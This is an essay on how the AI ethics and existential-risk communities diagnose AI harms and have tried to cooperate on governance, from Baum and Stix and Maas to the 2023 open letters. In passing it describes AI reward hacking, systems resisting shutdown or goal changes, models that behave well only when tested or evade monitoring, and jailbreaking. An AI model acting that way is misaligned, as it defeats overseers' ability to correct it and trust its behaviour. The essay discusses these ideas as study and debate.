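# Cooperation between the present-harm and existential-risk communities on AI governance

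## The two research communities and their diagnoses

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and institutional rules through which governments and others try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Two groups of researchers and advocates have made much of the case for such rules. The present-harm community, usually called "AI ethics", works on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and the abuse of labour. The existential-risk community, usually called "AI safety", works on the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or that people will permanently lose control of it. Both want governments to regulate AI companies, but they have quarrelled in public over why. Since about 2018, some people on each side have tried to unite the two behind the same laws without first settling who is right. How far the two can cooperate depends on what they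 disagree about.

Both fields took shape in the mid-2010s, as companies and public agencies began to rely on machine learning, although *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces their roots to older work on the ethics of technology and on safety engineering. There was friction between them by the summer of 2016, when the White House held four symposia on AI. In *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk), Conn (2016) remarked on how often researchers at the symposia insisted that talks cover only short-term issues.

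### Fairness, accountability and transparency

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the present-harm community to research on bias in algorithms, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and societies shape each other. The community's two main venues, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), date from 2018. Fairness research looks for biases in data and models. Accountability research examines which person or institution must answer for a harm, and transparency research tries to make automated decisions intelligible to the people they affect.

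In a study from FAccT's first year, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The standard collections of test faces were mostly light-skinned, so for *Gender Shades* Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and labelled each face by skin type. The programs' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. A single overall accuracy figure would have hidden this gap from vendors and their customers.

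Researchers in the field also study workers managed by algorithms, people who cannot appeal automated decisions, and companies that collect data without consent. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the two literatures and found these topics almost entirely on the ethics side. The field's methods include bias audits, design work with the people a system affects, and standard documents that describe a model's training data and where the model performs badly. Some of the funding comes from large general-purpose foundations. The Ford and MacArthur foundations were among the first funders of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded in 2021 after parting from Google in a dispute over a research paper.

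### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

The worry about losing control of machines is older than either community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* finds it in a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines clever enough to improve themselves would quickly surpass human intelligence. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, built the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), around that prospect.

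The existential-risk community takes its vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His list of such risks includes "badly programmed superintelligence". In his example, the designers ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it complies by turning the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 (it closed in April 2024), and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a general audience. Even so, most academics long regarded the subject as "very fringe", as the AI professor David Krueger puts it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

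The research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made AI safety respectable among engineers. The researchers, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, avoided the topic of superintelligence, which they thought led to needlessly speculative discussion. They focused on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems.

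Two of the five problems, negative side effects and reward hacking, arise because the designer wrote down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision. A third, scalable oversight, arises when the objective is right but hard to check often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the owner every time. The remaining two, safe exploration and distributional shift, arise from the learning process. The robot should try out mopping techniques without putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet, and what it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

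None of these has an easy fix. For side effects, the naive remedy is to penalise the robot according to how far the room's present state is from its starting state. The robot would then leave the vase alone, but it would also resist every other source of change, including people who want to move the furniture. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But someone must then define "nothing", which is hard because a robot carrying a heavy box can cause harm by suddenly stopping.

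Later work has added methods for examining the internal workings of large models and monitoring the reasoning they write out before answering. Much of it appears on company websites, preprint servers and two online forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum; Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to the field. Researchers who expect transformative AI within a few years see little point in waiting months for reviewers. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, also count career advice, forecasting and prize competitions among the practices that hold the community together. AI companies employ many of its members. Most outside funders have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. The best known of these funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy),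 has given more than $205 million to work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, according to Transformer, a publication it also funds.

### What each side thinks has gone wrong

The present-harm community traces AI failures to inequalities that exist before a system is built. Institutions already treat people unequally, and their records reflect this. A system that learns from those records repeats the inequality faster and on more people, while appearing neutral. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the community as seeing AI failures as products of social and technical systems that "encode and scale historical inequities". On this account, asking whether an AI system does what it should also requires specifying whose interests define "should". Adding more dark-skinned faces to the training data would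 narrow the gap that *Gender Shades* measured, but it would not settle whether a police force ought to have the software. A force that already stops some people more than others could do those people more harm with an accurate version. The remedies that follow from this diagnosis are regulation, liability, and a say for the people affected.

The existential-risk diagnosis locates the fault in the systems and in how little anyone understands them. MIRI's *The Problem*, a stark version of this diagnosis, argues that engineers "grow" a modern AI model rather than design it line by line. They run a training procedure that adjusts a vast network until its outputs score well. The score measures behaviour, so a high score does not establish what the system is disposed to pursue. Evolution similarly selected for reproduction and produced people who like junk food. Companies want systems that can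 carry out long tasks despite setbacks, and a system that does this well will treat whatever blocks its goal as an obstacle, including an attempt to switch it off or change the goal. If such a system is more capable than people and its goal is even somewhat wrong, they may have no second try. Even a well-intentioned company with a diverse staff could build such a system, because the danger does not depend on prejudice or ill will.

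These diagnoses can describe the same failure. A face classifier trained mainly on light-skinned people and then used on people with darker skin is a textbook case of distributional shift. An engineer in the tradition of Amodei and colleagues would look for a method that handles unfamiliar inputs, or at least flags them. A present-harm researcher would ask why the company's training data included so few darker-skinned people, and why it sold the product without checking how well it worked on them. Both approaches ask good questions, and answering one doesn't answer the other.

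### Four disagreements in one

Arguments between the communities tend to run four separate disputes together.

The communities rank harms differently. Bristow and colleagues find that the existential-risk community holds mainly utilitarian values and counts future generations, while the present-harm community gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Bostrom (2002) illustrates how far these values can diverge, calling world wars and epidemics "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" when measured against the fate of humankind as a whole. Readers whose families suffered in such events may find this argument hard to accept. But many people who put extinction first do not dismiss other harms. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), calls the replacement of humans by smarter machines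 the more serious threat, but still thinks that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

The two communities also rely on different kinds of evidence. Present-harm research typically starts from a system in use and the people it has harmed. Existential-risk research has to anticipate harm, an approach Bostrom explicitly defended. He argued that the first atomic test counted as an existential risk because some scientists feared it would ignite the atmosphere, even though physics later ruled that out. Critics object to probabilities that are not based on anything measurable, and the wide variation in estimates supports their objection. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene soon, while Hinton has said 10% within twenty years and, on another occasion, more than 50%. Defenders reply that extinction would leave nobody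 to study it. Both methods have weaknesses, since researchers who wait for victims will be late for any harm that arrives all at once, and those who reason ahead of the data can convince themselves of almost anything.

The two communities agree more about causes than their slogans suggest. MIRI gives a technical account, but it also faults the companies for not taking the problem seriously. Bristow and colleagues list competitive pressure and weak accountability among the root causes that trouble both communities. Someone can fear loss of control over AI and attribute that risk mostly to corporate power.

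The two communities also distrust each other. Present-harm critics see a small, wealthy, largely white and male group that claims to speak for humanity. They point out that talk of extinction suits AI companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and draws regulators away from copyright and surveillance. Funders, evaluators and company staff do have social ties, and Transformer describes some who share offices, friends and sometimes homes. Existential-risk researchers complain that their critics offer insults or theories about motives instead of arguments. Conflicts of interest can't show whether a forecast is true, but they matter a good deal when a government chooses whom to consult or who may inspect a company's models.

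A person can take any combination of positions on these four questions, but the questions do not all affect legislation in the same way. A statute can leave the ranking of harms unsettled more easily than it can leave open what a company must show, or to whom.

### Misinformation and terrorist misuse

Some harms concern both communities. Häggström places misinformation from deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video of real people) under AI ethics, as a threat to democracy. But the same essay notes that OpenAI monitors its models for persuasion, one of four categories of dangerous capability, on the reasoning that an AI system without a body could still act through people it deceives.

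Terrorist misuse is even harder to assign to either community. Bostrom's list had a separate entry for a doomsday virus made by "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic", but it did not involve AI. The more recent fear is that an AI model could give such a person the expertise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covered only accidents, which by definition excludes deliberate attacks. Deliberate misinformation and terrorist misuse both fit the two diagnoses badly because the system does just what its user asks. Nobody has lost control of its goals, and the harm need not follow existing lines of inequality. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh nevertheless report growing attention in both literatures to malicious use, including "jailbreaking", the practice of writing prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

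### Trouble with the names

The two communities' concerns were once usually labeled "near-term" and "long-term", but both labels are misleading. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, while failures of control may cause serious damage within a decade or may already have begun to. The labels also favor one side by implying that people who work on discrimination are short-sighted. Häggström, who sympathizes mostly with AI safety, wants to abandon the labels because many experts expect the decisive breakthrough within years.

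The labels "ethics" and "safety" are little better. The belief that future generations deserve great moral weight is an ethical position, and bias is a safety issue for someone imprisoned because of a biased system. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini examine a definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Taken literally, it would include most FAccT research, though they find that AI safety researchers often speak and act as if the field were narrower. Naming the communities after the harm each puts first avoids part of the problem, but it still suggests two unified blocs. Bristow and colleagues identify many more groups in the debate, including security professionals, open-source developers, people in the majority world, and "accelerationists" who want AI built faster.

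Many people fit neither bloc. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the two founding figures of the existential-risk side, opened a joint chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, with an imagined bank whose mortgage algorithm rejects black applicants although it is not given their race. An auditor might discover that it relies on addresses in poor neighbourhoods. They demanded that such systems be transparent and that someone be answerable for them, which could have come from a FAccT paper. Amodei and colleagues declared strong support for work on privacy and fairness before turning to accidents. Häggström has aspired to work in both fields for more than a decade. By Roytburg and Miller's keyword count, about half of the researchers with two or more papers have used the vocabulary of both.

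## Early proposals for cooperation, 2018–2022

The first academic proposals for cooperation appeared between 2018 and 2021. They began from the suspicion that the line between the two communities might be in the wrong place, since so many researchers fit neither. Over those years, the proposals came to require less and less agreement. The earliest called for regrouping the whole field around a concern for society, while the latest required only joint support for particular policies and left the communities free to disagree about nearly everything else.

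### Attempts to redraw the line

Baum (2016), a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that some actions would help with both existing AI and superintelligence, so nobody had to choose between them. The academic version, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018), divided AI experts into "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to radically transformative AI. These groups only partly match the present-harm and existential-risk communities. Many presentists were engineers who built narrow systems and left social problems to others. They avoided talking about human-level machines because nobody could test claims about them and because earlier hype had embarrassed the field. Some futurists simply wanted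 to build such machines.

Baum proposed dividing the field by motive instead, into "societalists", who think people should develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who think people should develop it for its own sake. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who had written in *The New York Times* that worry about superintelligence was a distraction, would then be on the same side as Bostrom. To show how this might sound, Baum rewrote a passage of Crawford's article. In his version, the distraction is the celebration of AI as a scientific triumph, and the problems include a possible existential threat as well as inequality.

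Baum thought societalists of both kinds could persuade more AI researchers to care about the consequences of their work. They could also work on technical problems that arise in both present and future systems. His model for this was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei had reported was praised by both factions. Finally, they could build up expertise in government, since lawyers who learn how AI works in order to regulate today's products would be better prepared for later ones.

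A present-harm researcher might have had doubts about this offer. Baum expected some of the people who took up near-term harms to reflect on their ethics and come to value future generations, which sounds more like recruitment than reconciliation. Baum also argued that what is now long-term AI will one day be near-term, and that researchers in the habit of caring about consequences will still have that habit. This argument doesn't require anyone to change their values. The policy advice was weaker. Baum favoured general wording, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", so that laws would survive changes in technology. Both communities could accept that wording, but only because it doesn't address their disagreements.

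In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led two research centres at Cambridge, published *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page piece in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Near vs long term AI*, they thought that the split into two camps was a mistake and that the connections between the two perspectives deserved more attention.

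A year later, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined what the split consisted of. Writers were using "near-term" and "long-term" for several different things, sometimes within one definition. A guide to careers in AI policy, for instance, defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions:

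- **Capabilities:** whether to study today's systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects on society or effects far in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to work on well-understood problems or on speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to work on harms of every size or to give priority to the largest.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a researcher's position on one does not determine their position on the others. For example, an algorithm already in use may entrench an inequality for generations, which is a long-term impact of a near-term capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that dividing the field into two camps had led researchers to neglect such cases, and most of their own work was on them. They found a tension between certainty and extremity, because the worst conceivable harms are among the hardest to study. The AI researcher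 Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The picture of two camps also led opponents to mistake what they disagreed about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Two other researchers pointed out in reply that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was close. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger in advance.

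Prunkl and Whittlestone recommended that researchers say which sense of the words they mean, state their assumptions and try to understand other people's. This would clear up cases like Etzioni's. It would help less when people understand each other and still disagree. For example, someone who believes in helping the worst-off first is likely to choose work on social justice regardless of the forecasts for advanced AI.

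### Sunstein's agreements without a shared theory

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) instead suggested leaving such stubborn disagreements unresolved. Charlotte Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI at the time, and Matthijs Maas worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

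Sunstein was trying to explain how courts manage to function even though the judges on a panel may hold opposing views of liberty or equality. Judges cannot wait for philosophers to settle the matter, because they have many cases to decide quickly, and they must keep working together afterwards. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) held that they cope by looking for agreement on particulars before general principles. They first ask who should win the case. If they agree on that, they look for a narrow reason that all of them can accept, and then they stop. They take up a more general principle only if they cannot decide the case without one. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) wrote that judges who get stuck on an abstraction move to something more particular. The philosopher John Rawls was more interested in the opposite route, in which people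 who disagree about particulars find abstract principles they can share.

Laws that protect endangered species are one of Sunstein's examples. Some supporters believe people have obligations to nature itself. Others want stable ecosystems, or hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can all vote for the same law without agreeing on why species matter.

The seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission had to write guidelines for criminal sentences. Some people urged them to rank crimes by the punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but no evidence linked small differences in sentencing to crime rates. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the typical sentences judges had imposed in the past, giving specific reasons where it departed from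 them.

Sunstein thought this approach saves time, lets people with deep convictions show each other respect, and makes defeat easier to bear, since the losers in a case "lose a decision, but not the world" and can still use their theory in the next case. But people can agree on a bad result, and Sunstein allowed that the commission might have built ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines by copying past practice. That possibility should particularly worry the present-harm community, whose members make the same complaint about algorithms trained on historical records.

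Sunstein also applied the term to agreements on general standards. When creating regulatory agencies, legislators have often required that rules be "feasible" or "reasonable", or that they provide "a margin of safety". They could agree on those words because each legislator could interpret them differently. People who took no part in the agreement then had to decide what the words required. A general standard can therefore postpone most of the dispute that a ruling in a particular case would settle.

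The idea fits courts better than campaigns. Judges have to rule on the case in front of them, whereas advocates can drop a bill and campaign for a different one. Sunstein also recognised no taboo on invoking grand theories in democratic politics. Stix and Maas therefore needed to give a reason for AI researchers to behave somewhat like judges.

### The case for a united front

Stix and Maas argued that an incompletely theorized agreement makes sense when people cannot resolve a disagreement soon but share a practical problem that cannot wait. AI policy was young in 2021, and its vocabulary and institutions were still unsettled. They feared that the opportunity to shape it would pass. Politicians who watched the two communities quarrel might start to treat them as rival interest groups instead of as a body of experts. Meanwhile, people who described AI as an arms race between countries might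 organise faster.

Stix and Maas cited nanotechnology as a historical warning. In 2003 the engineer K. Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley argued in print about whether machines could ever build objects molecule by molecule. Stix and Maas thought the dispute entrenched a caricature of the field and made it miss a chance to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly. The case closely resembles that of AI. Baum had already noted that most nanotechnology researchers wanted attention and money to go to near-term work at the expense of long-term possibilities.

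Both of their success stories involved collaboration. In 1975, biologists who feared that recombinant DNA technology might produce new infectious diseases met at Asilomar in California, agreed on shared standards and discussed the dangers openly, which helped inform politicians and the public. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists worked together against anti-ballistic missile systems. They kept to a few concrete policy goals, won over key officials in the US administration and stayed in contact with Soviet scientists. This work prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

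Three cases are too few to show that unity brings influence, and Stix and Maas were suitably cautious about the nanotechnology one. The missile case also fits their argument less well, because its scientists succeeded partly by spreading a new understanding of how nuclear deterrence works. They agreed on the problem as well as on what to demand, so the case is good evidence that unity helps but weak evidence that it helps without a common theory. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Stix and Maas mention in passing, is a closer precedent. Its drafters accepted a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from, though the list left a great deal open about how to apply it.

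Stix and Maas believed that the differences between the communities were smaller than they looked. Surveillance, automation and military AI already cause problems that will probably grow as the technology improves. A society that handles them badly will be more vulnerable to whatever comes next, so even someone who cares only about catastrophe has reason to work on them. They answered the objection that rules written for today's systems will be obsolete before advanced AI arrives by arguing that few people seemed to hold this view firmly and that good policy might last longer.

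They suggested four areas for joint work. In each, the two communities could want the same policy for different reasons.

1. **Publishing research.** Both communities could ask researchers to consider possible misuse before releasing their work. Some would have criminals, misinformation or the abuse of vulnerable people in mind, and others the long-term risks of developing advanced AI in the open.
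2. **Military AI.** Activists and lawyers with both outlooks had already worked together for years on international rules, and the Future of Life Institute was part of that effort.
3. **Disinformation.** People who cannot find out what is true make poor decisions about present problems and future ones alike.
4. **Manipulation and surveillance.** Governments and companies can use opaque systems to steer what people see and do. The present-harm community objects to this as a loss of privacy and freedom today. Some existential-risk researchers also fear "value lock-in", in which one generation gains the means to impose its values on all later ones.

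Stix and Maas also saw room for joint research on how to influence AI companies. Nobody knew for certain whether public criticism of a faulty product makes its developer fix it, or whether codes of ethics change what programmers do at work, and both communities needed the answers.

Each community already had some reason to care about the four policy areas, but none of the areas centres on discrimination or loss of control, the harms the two communities are best known for addressing. Cooperation on these areas therefore requires little of either side, and it doesn't show how far either would go to support the other's main concern.

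### One audit rule with two incompatible reasons

A hypothetical bill illustrates the strengths and weaknesses of such agreements. Before selling an AI model to employers, a developer would have to pay for an audit by a body independent of the developer. The auditor would have to test for "serious risks" and report the results.

A civil-rights lawyer supports the bill because employers use such models to screen job applicants, and a rejected applicant cannot find out whether the model is biased. An AI safety researcher supports it because a model's good behaviour in the laboratory doesn't tell its developer how it will behave when people give it more power and less supervision. They disagree about which problem is the main one. The lawyer thinks the researcher's fear is science fiction that makes the companies' products sound impressive, while the researcher thinks biased hiring is unjust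 but trivial next to extinction.

This does not matter on the day of the vote. Both want an independent auditor with access to the model, and both oppose an amendment that would let developers audit themselves. A legislator may even find the request more convincing because it comes from two people who strongly dislike each other.

The bill passes, and a regulator must decide what the auditor tests. The lawyer wants thousands of matched job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or ethnicity, to see whether the model scores them differently. She or he also wants the auditor to return once employers are using the model, because the harm depends partly on how they use it. The researcher wants to find out, before anyone can buy the model, whether it will evade its monitoring software or help a user make a weapon. Suppose the fee pays for 100 days of work, but the lawyer's tests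 need 70 days and the researcher's need 60. The regulator must then cut 30 days of testing. To decide whose tests to cut, it must judge which harm deserves more attention, a question the two supporters set aside to pass the bill.

They will probably disagree about the auditor's report as well. The lawyer wants all of it published so that rejected applicants can use it in court, but the researcher wants to withhold any details that would show a terrorist how to misuse the model.

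The trouble comes from the phrase "serious risks", which is a general standard like "margin of safety". Stix and Maas warned against such standards, contrasting a certification scheme that names its safety tests with a principle such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". In their view, agreeing on the vague principle would discourage open argument without producing a usable policy. It would also leave the decision to others. In the example, the regulator's staff must choose the tests, and the developers, who were not party to the agreement, will be eager to advise them.

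The two supporters could have written both sets of tests into the bill, along with a fee that covers 130 days, so that nobody would need to rank the harms. But a longer and more expensive bill gives opponents more to attack and might not pass. Supporters often have to leave a bill vague to win a majority.

Stix and Maas conceded that even a precise agreement can break down easily, because the parties have never worked out the conditions under which it holds. The researcher might learn that some models behave well only while being tested. Passing an audit would then not show that a model is safe, and the researcher might demand a ban on building stronger models instead. The lawyer might decide that no employer should let even audited software choose among applicants, and that audits make a bad practice look acceptable.

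Stix and Maas also called these agreements a stopgap. A quick deal on one policy can end a discussion early that would have led both sides to prefer another. If the lawyer and the researcher had argued longer, they might have agreed on a law making developers liable for either kind of harm. Stix and Maas admitted that their proposal assumes that AI policy is urgent and that the underlying dispute will not end soon. They expected most scholars in the field to share the first assumption, but a critic could reject either.

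### Relations in 2022

A year and a half later, the communities had not become noticeably friendlier. In August 2022 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in the Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* that the two camps "sometimes stridently dislike each other". Ethics researchers accused alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people actually want, of neglecting real problems to obsess over future ones that might never come.

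Piper compared this with climate science, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, took up the comparison. Scientists who study the present effects of warming don't usually condemn those who study its long-term effects, and scientists who model the worst cases don't call research on heatwaves a waste of time. According to the post, the fields differ because climate change has known solutions, some of which the US Congress had just voted to fund, while AI has no clear solution and no obvious limit to the harm it could do.

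Another difference is that greenhouse gases cause today's heatwaves and would also cause the worst future outcomes, so climate scientists who disagree about priorities can still ask for the same cut in emissions. The AI communities had not agreed on a single cause of both present harms and existential risk, and a measure that reduced discrimination would not necessarily reduce the risk of loss of control.

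In November 2022, a couple of weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a talk in Austin. He had recently taken leave from the University of Texas to work on safety at OpenAI. Häggström recounts that Aaronson had believed only months earlier that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Aaronson likened them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. Häggström thought the joke went too far but contained an uncomfortable amount of truth.

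## The 2023 open letters and the charge of distraction

When Aaronson made that joke, the quarrel was still mostly confined to specialists. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI followed ChatGPT with the release of a stronger model, GPT-4. That spring, two organisations from the existential-risk community published open letters that made news around the world, and present-harm researchers answered both. The exchange was an early test of Stix and Maas's advice, because the two sides already wanted several of the same laws.

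### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in late March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the labs would not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outsiders auditing the results. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the proposal would not stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

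The letter also recommended measures to policymakers, including new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and large computing clusters, watermarks for synthetic media, an auditing and certification system, liability for harm, and public funding for technical safety research.

Parts of the letter resemble work published at FAccT, and its first note cites a FAccT paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). The paper criticises ever-larger language models and was at the centre of Gebru's dispute with Google. More than 2,000 people had signed the letter by 31 March, and the total later passed 31,000. The four researchers behind the paper rejected the letter.

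Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. In their view, the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a mass scale, the spread of synthetic media that reproduce prejudice, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They attributed this neglect to what they called the dangerous ideology of longtermism, the belief that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

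Gebru and colleagues also objected to the letter's description of AI as a "powerful digital mind", arguing that it leads people to see the software as the one acting and lose sight of the company that built it. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to be accountable for their products' outputs. They also wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as moderators traumatised by filtering its outputs and artists whose work companies had used. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted one of the four, Margaret Mitchell, as saying that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Mitchell also complained that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4".

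The two documents overlap a good deal when only the demands are compared:

| Measure | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Marking synthetic media | Watermarks and provenance systems | Clear disclosure to the public |
| Company responsibility | Liability for harm | Builders answer for their products' outputs |
| Outside checks | Audits and certification | No specific proposal |
| Disclosure | No specific proposal | Training data and model designs |
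| Limits on development | Six-month pause | No position on the pause itself |
| Who should decide | Not "unelected tech leaders" | The same, with a say for those most affected |

The two communities could have reached an incompletely theorized agreement on the first two rows, but they did not. One reason is that an open letter enacts nothing, so signing it mostly means publicly endorsing its account of the problem. A legislator, by contrast, can vote to enact a bill's clauses whatever its other supporters believe. Gebru and colleagues considered the letter's account of the problem the harmful part.

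The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. To show that AI was becoming "human-competitive", the letter cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a Microsoft paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in the same model. Writing in Scientific American later in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender used both as examples of corporate research that is full of hype and doesn't measure what it purports to. OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and Microsoft its partner's. Even so, the reply's treatment of human-competitive AI as imaginary now looks less accurate than its list of harms.

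### Extinction in one sentence

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories on the first day. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them, and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

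According to its short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was meant to make it easier for people to voice concerns about the most severe risks, which they had found difficult. It mentioned no pause, audit or law, so Bengio, who had signed the March letter, could sign alongside the heads of companies that the letter had asked to stop. The signatories agreed on a principle and left every decision open, which is nearly the reverse of Sunstein's method, where judges agree on who wins a case without settling the principle.

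The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned misinformation and malicious use in the press release as immediate problems to deal with alongside extinction risk, but the widely quoted sentence left them out. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a critique published the next day, asked why the organisers had singled out extinction. It argued that a pandemic was still going on, that the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that the statement left out climate change. It also argued that if the company leaders really thought their present systems or the next ones might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

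In June, a *Nature* editorial also told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), the editors called talk of existential risk fearmongering and likened it to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. They also thought that the image of an all-powerful machine suited technology companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

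Huw Price, a philosopher and co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied that the editors had ignored a basic rule of safety: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the actual risk nearer 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price suggested that figure as a very rough upper limit for a technology that might kill everyone. He argued that anyone who wants to set the danger aside must therefore be extremely sure of being right, and that *Nature* could not possibly have had the expertise for that.

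Price answered the objection that nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe by arguing that risk managers always work with rough and disputed estimates. He also considered the worry that his rule would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a large enough disaster, and replied that the probabilities experts had given for AI were far from tiny. This is a good argument for studying the danger, but it doesn't establish that attention to it takes nothing away from other problems, and Price allowed that time and money are limited. An editor could accept his argument and still think that newspapers were giving extinction too much space.

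### The critique of "TESCREAL"

The remark about longtermism in the reply to the pause letter grew into a full theory. In a paper published in 2024, Gebru and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, asked why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They found the motive in seven overlapping belief systems and named the set after their initials, TESCREAL:

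- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance themselves.
- **Extropianism and cosmism:** humanity or its successors should spread through space and take on new forms.
- **Singularitarianism:** superhuman intelligence is coming fairly soon.
- **Rationalism:** the movement around Yudkowsky, which tries to improve how people reason.
- **Effective altruism and longtermism:** the movements concerned with doing the most good and with the far future.

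Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures, traced funding between organisations, and drew on histories of eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises four features they say the movements share. All have roots in transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed, and many of the same people belong to several of them. All promise either paradise or doom. Discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ persist among their members. Billionaires have funded them with enormous sums. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* concludes that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the movement uses the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

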